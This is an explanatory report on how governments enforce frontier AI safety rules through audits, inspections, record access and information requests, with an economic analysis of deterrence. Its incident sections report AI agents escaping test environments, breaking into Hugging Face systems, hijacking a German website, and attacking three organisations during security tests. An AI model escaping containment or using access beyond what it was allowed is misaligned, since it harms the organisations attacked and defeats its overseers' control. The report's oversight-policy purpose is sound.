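# Enforcing AI safety rules through audits and access to developers' records: when it is worth the cost

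## What does it mean to enforce AI safety rules by audit and record access?

AI safety rules are duties that governments place on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The rules aim to make severe harms less likely, such as a biological weapon built with an AI model's help, a large cyberattack, or an AI system escaping its developer's control. Most of the conduct that matters takes place inside the company, where customers and officials cannot see it. To learn whether a developer complies, an authority has to send someone to inspect the company or read the developer's records. Governments have started to do both. Each takes money and staff time, slows work down and exposes secrets, so a legislature has to ask how much safety it gets in return.

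### The rules, and how a developer breaks them

Many of the rules are based on a safety framework, which is a developer's own written plan for assessing and limiting severe risks. Some laws require the developer to publish its framework and follow it. Twelve companies had published one by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). Other rules apply whatever the framework contains. The violations below are invented examples of what an enforcer would look for.

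| Rule | A violation |
|---|---|
| Keep to the published safety framework | Under the framework a safety committee must approve every release. The chief executive releases a model without asking it. |
| Test before release | Staff run the promised weapons test on an early version of a model, and the company releases a later, stronger version untested. |
| Secure the model | Engineers leave the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy it, on a server that every employee can open. |
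| Report incidents | An AI agent breaks out of its test environment. Staff repair the fault and nobody tells the authority. |
| Make no false statements | The company announces that it monitors all internal use of its models, while its monitor covers about half. |

Some violations would come to light without an enforcer, because a stolen model may turn up on the internet. But if a company skips a required test and the model happens to be harmless, outsiders have no reason to ask questions, and the company learns that it can skip the test without consequences.

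Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which checks whether a developer keeps its promises, from an adequacy review, which checks whether those promises are any good. A developer can comply fully with a weak framework. For that reason, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to measure companies against the law and industry best practice as well as their own claims, since auditors would have little to verify at a company that claims almost nothing.

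### Audits, inspections, record access and information requests

People use these terms loosely, and the differences matter for both cost and effect.

An **audit** is a structured check, by someone outside the developer, of whether its practices and claims meet a stated standard. Part of this is what Brundage and colleagues call verification, which means confirming a specific claim, such as how much computing power went into training a model. The rest is evaluation, which means measuring what a model or an organisation is like. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues) divides the process into settling the method, collecting the evidence and judging it, and different bodies can handle each stage. An audit can examine the model, the systems around it, such as access controls and logging, or the way the company decides on a release. *How frontier AI companies could implement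 an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) applies that division to auditors who work for the company and report to its board. They may see more than an outside auditor, but they fall outside the definition here because they are part of the organisation being examined. How much confidence an outside audit supports depends on how deeply the auditor could look, and auditors can express this as a graded assurance level.

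An **inspection** is a check that a public authority carries out or orders, on site or remotely, whether or not the developer agrees. *Regulatory Enforcement and Inspections* (2014), published by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses the term for any visit or check by authorised officials, including checks of documents. An inspection differs from a voluntary audit in who controls the questions. When three outside researchers investigated a security incident at OpenAI in 2026, they worked to seven questions that the parties had agreed in advance, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report (Goyal, Cen and Ho, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, 2026). An inspector with legal powers can ask further questions without the company's consent. The categories can overlap, since an audit is also an inspection if an authority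 orders the developer to admit a private auditor.

**Record access** is the legal right to see a developer's internal documents. Its closest model is bank supervision, which Wills describes in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*. Even when they suspect no wrongdoing, bank supervisors read non-public documents outside the normal investigatory process, interview employees at every level and ask for more data when something puzzles them.

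An **information request** is a formal demand from an authority for documents or answers, with penalties for false or missing replies where the law provides them. The developer searches its own records and writes the answers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a voluntary version in which METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, sent a detailed questionnaire to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The replies included facts that were not in the companies' public documents.

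These are all ways to get information, and none of them stops a release. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) compares an evaluator with a desk inside the company to a bank supervisor. The evaluator can write a report, while the supervisor can start with a question, move to a warning and then an order, and finally freeze a product. The bank knows each step in advance. Legal systems differ in what they let authorities demand from AI developers and in what authorities may do with the answer.

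### One skipped test

Suppose a developer has promised in its safety framework to test whether the final version of every model helps users with biological weapons. The test takes two weeks but the release date is ten days away, so the team uses a good result from a version one month older. The company trains the model further, releases it and states in a published report that the model passed.

An auditor with black-box access, who can question the released model and read its answers but see nothing else, could run their own weapons test. They would find out whether the model is dangerous but not what the company did before the release, so if the model turned out harmless, the violation would stay hidden. An auditor who also received the original test report could compare the version number in it with the version on sale and discover that they differ, provided the report gave a version number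 and the terms of the audit covered the question.

An information request would take the least effort to investigate the omission. The authority asks for a dated list of all safety tests on the released version. An honest developer would reveal the omission within days, while a dishonest one would have to lie in writing, which is a further offence and leaves evidence. But the authority cannot tell from the list alone whether it is true, and it must think to ask about versions in the first place.

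With record access, officials could check the reply. The test system logs each run and the model version it used, and the minutes of the release meeting list who approved what. The staff messages probably include an engineer asking whether the old result would do. Together, these records would show that the developer skipped the test and whether it did so by mistake or deliberately, which matters a good deal when an authority chooses a penalty. They would not show how the released model would have scored, so someone would still have to run the test.

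An on-site inspection lets officials question engineers and open the test system themselves instead of reading what the company chose to export from it. Charnock and colleagues stress that the people who build and run safety systems know a lot that nobody has written down. But inspectors may overlook what they did not come to examine. A team sent to check the security of the model's weights might leave without looking at a single test log, and the developer could then point to a recent inspection.

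### The records at stake

Brundage and colleagues list several dozen kinds of information that an auditor might want. Most disputes about access concern five groups of records:

- **Evaluation results**, with the prompts, scoring rules and transcripts behind the scores. A score alone does not reveal whether the testers tried hard. Charnock and colleagues note that the transcripts may show weak attacks, or a test that left out part of the system.
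- **Training and monitoring logs.** These record which version of a model existed when, how much computing power each training run used, what AI agents did inside the company and which alerts the monitoring software raised.
- **Incident files**, which show what went wrong, when staff noticed and what they did next.
- **Minutes of release decisions**, with the approval emails and board papers that belong to them.
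- **Staff messages**, such as chat channels and email threads about safety problems.

Much of the records' value comes from comparing them. An enforcer needs both policies and logs to see where what happened differed from what the company intended. Homewood and colleagues sort a reviewer's sources by how close they are to actual practice, from organisation charts and published policies, through internal reports and staff interviews, to code and monitoring systems. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that some of the evidence, including part of the operating logs and complaint records, is held by the companies that deploy a model rather than by its developer.

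Staff messages are the hardest case for record access. They are often the best evidence of what people knew, but as Charnock and colleagues warn, they also mix safety matters with personal information and business strategy. An official looking for one conversation therefore reads many others.

Publishing more would help, since public claims at least give auditors something to check. But Brundage and colleagues observe that public reports rarely give the exact conditions of a test. Readers also cannot know whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. In the invented case above, the public report contained the false claim. Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some details. A full account of how a model might assist a weapons maker would itself assist one, and a detailed map of a company's defences would help an attacker. Companies also use some models only internally and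 never describe them to the public. Even close study of a released model has limits, because bad behaviour that appeared halfway through training can leave no visible trace in the finished version. Charnock and colleagues take this risk from work by the evaluation firm Apollo Research. Developers resist opening their files to protect trade secrets and privacy, but these concerns favour confidential access more than no access.

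### How inspection can reduce harm

Inspections, audits and record access can prevent harm by deterring violations, getting problems fixed early and teaching the regulator. These mechanisms differ enough that a scheme can succeed at one and fail at the others.

Deterrence can change what a developer does before an inspector arrives. A company that expects to be checked, and penalized if it fails, has a reason to run the test. This can influence even developers that are never inspected, so it may be the cheapest benefit. Homewood and colleagues cite research from 2005 in which employees tended to perform better when they expected an audit. That supports the general idea but is far from showing that a frontier developer would delay a valuable release.

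Early repair means finding a fault while someone can still fix it. It needs no penalty, and it can correct honest mistakes, which deterrence mostly cannot prevent because nobody chose to make them. Brundage and colleagues report that government testers in Britain and the United States have found safety problems in AI models before release, and that the developers then dealt with them. Early repair depends almost entirely on timing. If an inspector discovers a skipped test a year after release, the finding may still justify a fine, but the public has been exposed to the risk for that year.

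The third benefit is what the regulator learns. Wills argues that regular access to non-public information builds expertise inside government, gives early warning of new capabilities and lets officials pass good safety practices from one developer to another. This is valuable even if every developer complies. Access also lets a government postpone detailed rules until it knows enough to write sensible ones. This benefit is the hardest of the three to quantify, and a calculation that counts only violations caught will leave it out.

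Heavy penalties strengthen deterrence, but they also give employees a reason to say less, so an authority that punishes everything it finds may end up with less information. Charnock and colleagues expect that some staff may censor themselves in front of evaluators or move sensitive discussions to channels the evaluators cannot see.

### What counts as cost-effective

An enforcement measure is more cost-effective the more harm it averts per unit of total cost. That total includes the authority's spending on salaries, technical training, and secure storage for what the inspectors collect. It also includes costs to the developer, because engineers answer questions instead of building things, lawyers review documents before handing them over, and a release may be delayed. If the prospect of inspection makes a company run a test that it would otherwise have skipped, the cost of that test counts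 too. So does the loss of privacy for employees whose messages officials read and for users whose conversations are in the logs. A leak of trade secrets or security details would add to the total.

Fines do not belong on the cost side of the ratio. A $10 million fine leaves the developer $10 million poorer and the treasury $10 million richer. Economists call this a transfer, because society has used up nothing. The time that inspectors spend on audits and lawyers spend fighting over fines is a real cost, because it can't be used again for something else. Fines still affect the other side of the ratio, because fear of them deters developers from breaking the rules.

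That other side is harder to measure. The OECD's later toolkit for assessing inspectorates uses food safety to explain why. Inspectors neither cook the food nor eat it. They can only try to influence the people who do, so when illness falls, it is hard to tell how much the inspectors contributed. This is harder still with frontier AI, because the harms that matter most are rare or have not yet happened, and an authority cannot count catastrophes that did not happen. Any estimate of harm averted therefore has to be indirect, based on how developers behave when they expect a check and what inspectors find when they make one.

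## What can authorities already demand to see, and what penalties back the demand?

The European Union has the broadest powers over frontier developers' records. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, has been able to demand documents from developers, examine their models and fine them if they refuse. In the United States the powers come from laws in California, New York and Illinois, and from a federal consumer-protection law that predates AI models.

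### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models and also requires developers of the most advanced ones to assess and reduce systemic risks, including large cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI acting outside human control. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later and had to rely on goodwill until then. OpenAI gave it access to a new model, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, while Anthropic was still under pressure to let EU institutions examine Claude Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities worried them. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission would make sure to get that access, if it needed it, once its enforcement powers began.

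Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can ask a developer for the documentation the Act requires it to keep, and for any further information the Commission needs to judge whether the developer complies. The Act does not list what counts as further information, so a request could plausibly cover test logs, minutes of release meetings or staff messages. The Commission does not have to suspect a violation first, but it must state its legal basis and purpose, say what it wants and by when, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The developer's lawyers may write the reply, but the developer remains responsible for its contents.

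The Commission could use such a request to look into the skipped weapons test, but the developer would still search its own files. The Act's articles on general-purpose models do not mention entering offices or questioning staff. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, does have those powers over some finished AI products, including those a developer builds on its own model. Inspectors might therefore be able to visit a company over its chatbot but not over the underlying model.

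The Commission can also examine a model itself. Article 92 allows this when the answers to information requests are not enough to assess compliance, or when the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. Its procedural rules, Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, set out how far the access can go:

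- the model's weights and source code
- the computers that host the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's internal state while it runs
- every level of access that the developer's own employees have.

This amounts to white-box access, in which evaluators see a model's internal workings as well as its answers. The Commission can require the developer to switch off logging so that it cannot watch what the evaluators do. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must check whether the expert has had contracts with the developer over at least the previous 12 months and whether the expert's security is adequate. The developer may object to the choice of expert.

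If the Commission finds a problem, Article 93 allows it to ask the developer to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are requests, but ignoring one can lead to a fine. The developer can also offer commitments, and the Commission may make them binding and close the matter. In urgent cases, the procedural rules allow the Commission to keep a model off the market before opening a formal case, if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act.

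Article 101 caps fines at 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the Act's substantive rules, failing to answer an information request or answering it badly, refusing access to a model, or ignoring a requested measure. It must show intent or negligence, so a careless answer can be fined as heavily as a deliberate lie, although the fine must reflect how serious the violation was.

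Collecting a fine takes time. The Commission has to send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the violation to impose a fine. Each information request restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time in court. A test that a company skipped in 2026 could therefore lead to a fine in the 2030s.

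### How the Commission has used its powers

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026), the Commission says it prefers to start with informal technical dialogues with developers and may turn to its formal powers when the dialogues are not sufficient.

The Commission first used those powers in late August 2026. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received information requests. The briefing on Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but at least some must have been sent earlier. The briefing divides them into two sets. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible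 for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set covered copyright and transparency, and went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined the informal talks. The number of companies contacted is therefore a poor measure of how closely the Commission was checking for catastrophic risks.

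By then the Commission knew about several safety incidents. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during security tests. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) traces those attacks to a testing partner's configuration error, which left the model with real internet access. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In September the Commission confirmed that it had received OpenAI's incident report on a German website that the company's agents had hijacked in the spring. Its spokesperson said such reports must be precise about the planned remedies, according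 to Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*.

In October the AI Office sent both companies questions about the incidents. It asked how many there had been, whether they had affected European organisations and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments. *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, on the Italian technology site Punto Informatico, reports that Virkkunen had called a meeting of the scientific panel on 9 October and that the questions followed the panel's advice. KultureGeek reports that each company received two requests and that the replies arrived on 24 November.

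The next step would be a formal investigation. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had sent information requests and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings starts the process that can end in a fine, but the procedural rules let the Commission demand records and examine a model before then.

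This record is too short to show how well the powers work. In the July incidents, the Commission learned of the problem from the companies and then used its powers to ask for details. Nobody has yet reported an information request that uncovered a violation a developer was hiding.

### Does the AI Act cover models still in testing?

The incidents happened during tests, and some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply to models at that stage. Their argument has a basis in the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, reproduced in SpringLex (2024), which excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". If a model falls outside the definition, a developer could refuse to hand over records about it or to let the Commission examine it. Much of the conduct described in the previous section, such as monitoring AI agents inside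 the company, involves models that the public has never used.

A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the Commission will not apply the rules during the testing phase, but that they do apply once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This would probably cover the summer's incidents. It would do little for prevention, though, because the Commission could act only after a model had escaped, and not against a developer whose containment was equally poor but whose model happened not to escape.

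The Commission also has a broader argument that the Act applies before a model is released. Article 55 imposes duties on developers of models with systemic risk, and KultureGeek says these include assessing and reducing risks from the models' development. Bloomberg's sources similarly say that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission also says that companies must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, a duty that would make little sense if the Act applied only after release.

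The exclusion's wording also limits it to models that have not yet reached the market. A company that runs a risky internal test on a model it already sells could not easily rely on it. The hardest case is a new model that stays inside the company for months while staff and AI agents use it every day. Neither reading clearly settles that case, and no court has yet had to choose between them.

### The yearly audit in Illinois

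Illinois relies on an outside auditor. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026 and takes effect in January 2027. The act's main duties fall on large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. The law does not cover a company that builds a dangerous model with less computing power.

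From 1 January 2028, each of these developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an independent auditor every year. A company that first qualifies later has 90 days to start. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The Illinois Act, as enacted, requires an audit only of the section on frameworks, public reports, internal-use risk summaries and false statements. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so an auditor could complete the audit without checking whether the company had reported every incident. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit more broadly, as covering compliance with the Act's obligations.

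Within that scope, the developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. An auditor looking into the skipped weapons test could ask for the test logs and the minutes of the release meeting. The developer may require the auditor to read them at the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect secrets but make it harder to compare hundreds of log entries.

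The two sides could also disagree about what is reasonably necessary. Illinois can penalise a developer that fails to have the required audit performed, but the Act does not list withholding a file from the auditor as a separate violation. The state's attorney general would have to argue that an audit without the file was not the audit the law requires.

The auditor's report must say whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. Only the developer is sure to hold the full version, which it must keep for as long as the model is in use plus five years. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send that copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If officials ask for access to the report, the developer may still redact it to protect trade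 secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why. No clause obliges the developer to give officials an unredacted copy, although legislators evidently expected that officials might obtain one, since the Act exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from freedom-of-information requests.

Officials may therefore have trouble checking the auditor's work. A report could state that the developer departed from its framework in one respect, but the paragraph explaining how could be blacked out. The European Commission, by contrast, can ask for the underlying documents itself.

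Illinois is clearer than the EU about models used only inside the company. A developer's safety framework must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it proposes. The developer writes these summaries, and the Act gives the state no right to see the assessments themselves.

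The penalties are small compared with the European ones. A first violation costs up to $1 million and each later one up to $3 million. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The skipped test would violate the developer's own framework, and the false public report would be a separate violation. If a court treated the second as a subsequent violation, the two might cost up to $4 million. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act.

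### What California and New York can see

Much of the Illinois law is modeled on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. All three laws use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, although New York also requires that training cost more than $100 million. Authorities in California and New York mainly see what developers publish about their safety practices and report after an incident. Developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York. SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use. Penalties in California go up to $1 million per violation, while New York has the same $1 million and $3 million steps as Illinois.

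Officials therefore have to rely on the developer's own account. They could punish the false report in the skipped-test example, but only if a whistleblower or an accident gave them reason to doubt it.

Accounts disagree about whether New York, which amended its law after passing it, requires an outside audit. Levi and colleagues, who compared the three laws in July 2026, say that Illinois is the only state that requires one. New York therefore probably does not, but their comparison is a law firm's summary, and the amended statute itself would be stronger evidence.

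### Record access under consumer law

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can obtain internal records without any law on AI safety. Its governing statute bans unfair or deceptive business practices. When the FTC suspects one, it can issue a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena, for documents, written answers or testimony. If a company refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to order compliance, and the court can punish the company if it disobeys.

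In October 2026 the FTC sent such demands to Anthropic and OpenAI as part of an investigation into possible consumer-protection violations. It wanted documents about safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, which drew on reporting by Axios. The agency also planned to send demands to other organisations later. This could matter a good deal because the developer does not hold all the evidence. But the EU's information requests under Article 91 go only to the company that provides the model.

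Another advantage of the FTC's approach is that it applies regardless of how much computing power a model used or whether the model is on sale. If a company tells customers that it tests every model for weapons risks, the FTC can ask for the tests. But the investigation has to concern possible harm to consumers or a misleading claim. A developer that promised nothing and quietly skipped a test would be much harder to pursue, even if the danger to the public were the same. The FTC also cannot usually fine a company for a first deceptive practice under its general powers. It obtains an order against the practice, and the company faces fines if it breaks the order.

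### The powers side by side

| Authority | What allows a demand | Records within reach | Maximum penalty | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission (AI Act) | A need to assess compliance; for model evaluations, inadequate answers or a systemic risk | Documents and written answers; model weights, source code and hosting systems | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Information requests to more than 30 companies; formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly planned |
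| Illinois (SB 315) | A yearly audit from 2028; reporting duties | For the auditor, all materials reasonably necessary; for the state, a redacted audit report, risk summaries and incident reports | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| California (SB 53) | A new model, a regular reporting date or an incident | Published frameworks and reports, risk summaries, incident reports | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
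| New York (RAISE Act) | Publication duties or an incident | Published safety documents, incident reports | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Federal Trade Commission (consumer law) | A suspected unfair or deceptive practice | Documents, written answers and testimony, including from other organisations | No set fine for refusing; court sanctions for disobeying a court order | Demands sent to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 |

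## How can inspections that rarely catch anyone deter violations?

A company that breaks a rule usually gains immediately and with fair certainty, but it loses only if the authority finds out. If the loss is large enough, even a small chance of it can outweigh the gain, so inspections may prevent far more violations than they uncover. The strength of this effect depends on the size of the fine, the quality of the checks, and whether companies believe that the authority will keep checking.

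### The deterrence condition

Most economic work on the subject builds on an argument Becker (1974) made in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of a 1968 essay. Becker assumed that people break a law when they expect to gain more from doing so than from using their time and resources in other ways. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but differ in what they stand to gain or lose.

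For a developer, call the gain from a violation G. It might be the sales from an earlier release plus the money saved on testing. With probability p, the authority catches and punishes the violation. The developer then pays a fine F and suffers other losses L, such as legal fees, departing customers or an order to withdraw the model. On average the violation brings in G and costs p times (F + L), so it does not pay when

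p(F + L) > G.

The left side of this deterrence condition is the expected penalty, where p is the probability of detection. The condition assumes that the developer keeps its gain even if caught. If the authority can take the gain away, L should include that amount. It also assumes that the developer is risk neutral, meaning that it treats a 1% chance of losing $100 million like a certain loss of $1 million.

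Deterrence depends on the developer's own estimate of p, the chance of being caught. Polinsky and Shavell (2008, "Law, Public Enforcement of") point out that extra spending on enforcement deters nobody until people notice it, which may take some time. The gain from a violation and the penalty for it may also fall on different people. A manager who skips a test might earn a bonus for launching on time, while the company pays the fine.

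### Three chances multiplied together

The detection probability is a product:

p = (chance of a check) × (chance that the check finds the violation) × (chance that a sanction follows).

A yearly audit, like the one Illinois will require from 2028, raises the chance of a check to 100%, but only for the duties it covers. It has no direct effect on the other two chances.

Suppose an auditor has a 30% chance of noticing that the developer ran its weapons test on the wrong version of a model, and half of the violations that auditors notice lead to a sanction (both figures are invented). If every developer is audited each year, the chance of a sanction, p, is 1 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15. A developer that gained $10 million by skipping the test would then have to face a loss of about $67 million for the violation to be unprofitable on average. If the authority audited only one developer in five each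 year, p would fall to 0.03 and the necessary loss would rise to about $333 million.

Reliable punishment helps as much as better auditing. If every violation an auditor found led to a sanction, p would double to 0.30, and a loss of about $33 million would be enough to deter a violation without any more audits. Sanctions are a weak point in Illinois, where a redacted audit report may not provide enough evidence for a case.

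A developer that skips the test every year has a 15% chance of being caught in any one year and about a 56% chance (1 − 0.85⁵) of being caught at least once in five years. But it also gains another $10 million each year, so the trade-off in any single year is unchanged. The cumulative risk adds deterrence only if the authority, after catching one violation, also punishes the earlier ones.

The 56% figure also depends on each audit having an independent chance of catching the violation. An auditor who uses the same method every year will probably miss the same thing every year. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the method can detect this kind of violation, and that if it can, it does so in every audit. The chance of punishment within five years then drops to about 29%, and more audits could not raise it above 30%. Changing the auditor or the method from time to time would help more than repeating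 the same audit.

### What the statutory fines can deter

The table applies the condition to two maximum fines from the laws described earlier: $1 million for a first violation in Illinois and New York, and 3% of turnover in Europe, for a developer assumed to have a turnover of $50 billion. It leaves out all other losses.

| Detection probability | Largest gain that a $1 million fine deters | Largest gain that a $1.5 billion fine deters |
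|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10,000 | $15 million |
| 3% | $30,000 | $45 million |
| 15% | $150,000 | $225 million |
| 50% | $500,000 | $750 million |
| 100% | $1 million | $1.5 billion |

A developer of that size takes in about $1.9 billion every two weeks. If releasing a model two weeks early added 1% to sales over that period, skipping the test would bring in about $19 million. The American fine could not deter this even if the authority caught every violation. At a detection probability of 15%, deterrence would require the developer to expect about $127 million in other losses if caught. That is conceivable, since business customers might leave a supplier that lied about a weapons test. But most of the deterrence would then come from publicity, and the fine would contribute less than 1%.

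The European maximum fine looks more than sufficient by comparison, but the actual fine could be much lower. With the same 15% chance of detection, a fine of a tenth of the maximum deters violations that gain the developer up to $22.5 million, which is just enough to cover the violation in the example. The European Commission also does not audit every developer every year, so its chance of detecting a hidden violation could be well below 15%.

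A European case can take years, which weakens the threat further. If the developer discounts future money at 10% a year, losing $67 million seven years from now is equivalent to losing about $34 million today.

### Why not inspect rarely and fine heavily?

Since deterrence depends only on the product of the detection probability and the fine, an authority could cut inspections and raise fines to match. Checking one in ten developers with $667 million at stake deters as much as checking every developer with $67 million at stake, and costs the authority a tenth as much. The larger fine costs society almost nothing, because it only transfers money. Becker concluded from this reasoning that, if offenders are risk neutral, the cheapest policy is a detection probability close to zero combined with an enormous fine.

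Polinsky and Shavell base the fine on the harm a violation does. If that harm is h and the probability of catching a violation is fixed at p, the best fine is h/p. The expected fine then equals the harm, so a company breaks the rule only when it gains more than others lose. If the authority can also choose p, they agree with Becker that it should set the highest possible fine and inspect less often. They would even let the expected fine fall somewhat below the harm, because the extra violations do little net harm and enforcement costs less. A legislature that wants developers to obey a safety rule in every case would reject that last step and set the expected fine above what a developer could gain by breaking the rule.

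A fine deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. If a violation gains a developer $10 million and has a one in a thousand chance of being detected, deterring it would take a $10 billion fine, but a developer worth $2 billion would treat that as a $2 billion fine. This is a reason to punish the dangerous act instead of waiting for the harm. Suppose that skipping a test creates a one in 10,000 chance of $100 billion in damage. The expected harm is $10 million, and dividing that by a 15% chance of detection gives a fine of $67 million, which a large developer can pay. A penalty that applied only after the disaster would have to be at least $100 billion. But an authority can punish an act that has not yet hurt anyone only if it can find out about it, which inspections and access to records help it do.

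Courts may also refuse to impose fines they consider disproportionate. Polinsky and Shavell note that people judge a very high sanction for a minor act to be unfair. If a tenfold increase in the fine made a court a tenth as likely to impose it, the expected penalty would not change. When fairness limits the fine, the authority may have to check more often to make up the difference. But it may instead be better to check less often, because each extra check deters less when the fine is small.

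A rare, ruinous fine deters a risk-averse company more than its average cost would suggest. But bearing that risk is itself a harm, so Polinsky and Shavell find that the best fine may be well below the maximum. Becker, by contrast, reports that across seven serious crimes in the United States, the number of offences usually responded more to the probability of conviction than to the severity of punishment, which he interpreted as a sign that offenders like risk. Robbers and burglars are a poor guide to AI companies, though, and a large company whose shareholders own many other stocks is probably closer to neutral. An executive who expects to leave before any fine arrives could still act as if they liked risk.

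An authority weakens deterrence when it overlooks violations, which lowers p, and also when it punishes companies that obeyed the rule. Wrongful punishment makes obedience less attractive because deterrence depends on how much a violation raises the risk of punishment. If a developer that skips the test has a 15% chance of punishment and one that runs it has a 5% chance, skipping it adds only 10 percentage points of risk. Deterring a $10 million gain then requires a loss of $100 million, rather than the $67 million that would be enough if compliant developers were never punished. Very large fines make wrongful punishment more harmful, since they may drive careful companies out of the business or into excessive precautions.

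Wrongful sanctions are a real danger when the evidence comes from tests of an AI model, because a model can pass on one sample of questions and fail on another. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, asked when a rule based on such evidence can keep out every company that breaks it without also excluding any that comply. They proved that this is possible only if any random mixture of failing models also counts as failing. (The set of failing results must also be closed, a technical condition.)

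A checklist of several standards often fails this requirement. Suppose a regulator sets two safety tests, each with a pass mark of 70. One model scores 60 and 90, and another scores 90 and 60, so both fail. A company that sends half its users to each model averages 75 on both tests and passes. The regulator must either accept this or set a stricter rule that excludes some honest companies. But Singh and colleagues assume the regulator has only black-box access. An authority that could read the developer's records would see that two failing models produced the passing score.

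A maximum fine for every violation gives a company no reason to stop at a small one. A developer that already faces the maximum for skipping a test faces no further penalty for falsifying the report. The remedy, which Polinsky and Shavell call marginal deterrence, is to raise penalties with the harm or to work harder to detect the worst violations. But penalties for minor violations may then become too low to deter them. Illinois applies the same scale of fines to a skipped test and to a false report about it, so a court would have to set a higher fine for the false report.

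### When the authority decides as it goes

The argument so far assumes that the authority fixes the detection probability in advance. But an authority often decides case by case whether an inspection is worth the effort, and companies know this. Game theorists call the resulting contest an inspection game.

Suppose a developer gains $10 million by violating a rule but loses $50 million if an inspection reveals the violation. Each inspection costs the authority $1 million and always finds a violation if there is one. Catching a violator is worth $10 million to the authority, mainly because it prevents harm. If the authority inspected every time, the developer would comply and the authority would spend $1 million each time to find nothing, so it would stop inspecting. The developer would then start violating the rule, making inspection worthwhile again.

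No fixed pair of choices is stable. The only equilibrium, a situation in which neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour, is one in which both are unpredictable:

- The authority inspects just often enough to make the developer indifferent between complying and violating. That rate is G/(F + L), here 10/50, or 20%.
- The developer violates just often enough to make the authority indifferent between inspecting and staying at home. That rate is the cost of an inspection divided by the value of catching a violator, here 1/10, or 10%.

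If the developer's loss doubles to $100 million, the inspection rate falls to 10%, but the violation rate stays at 10% because it does not depend on the fine. A higher fine would deter the developer at first, but the authority would then find fewer violations and inspect less, until violating was as attractive as before.

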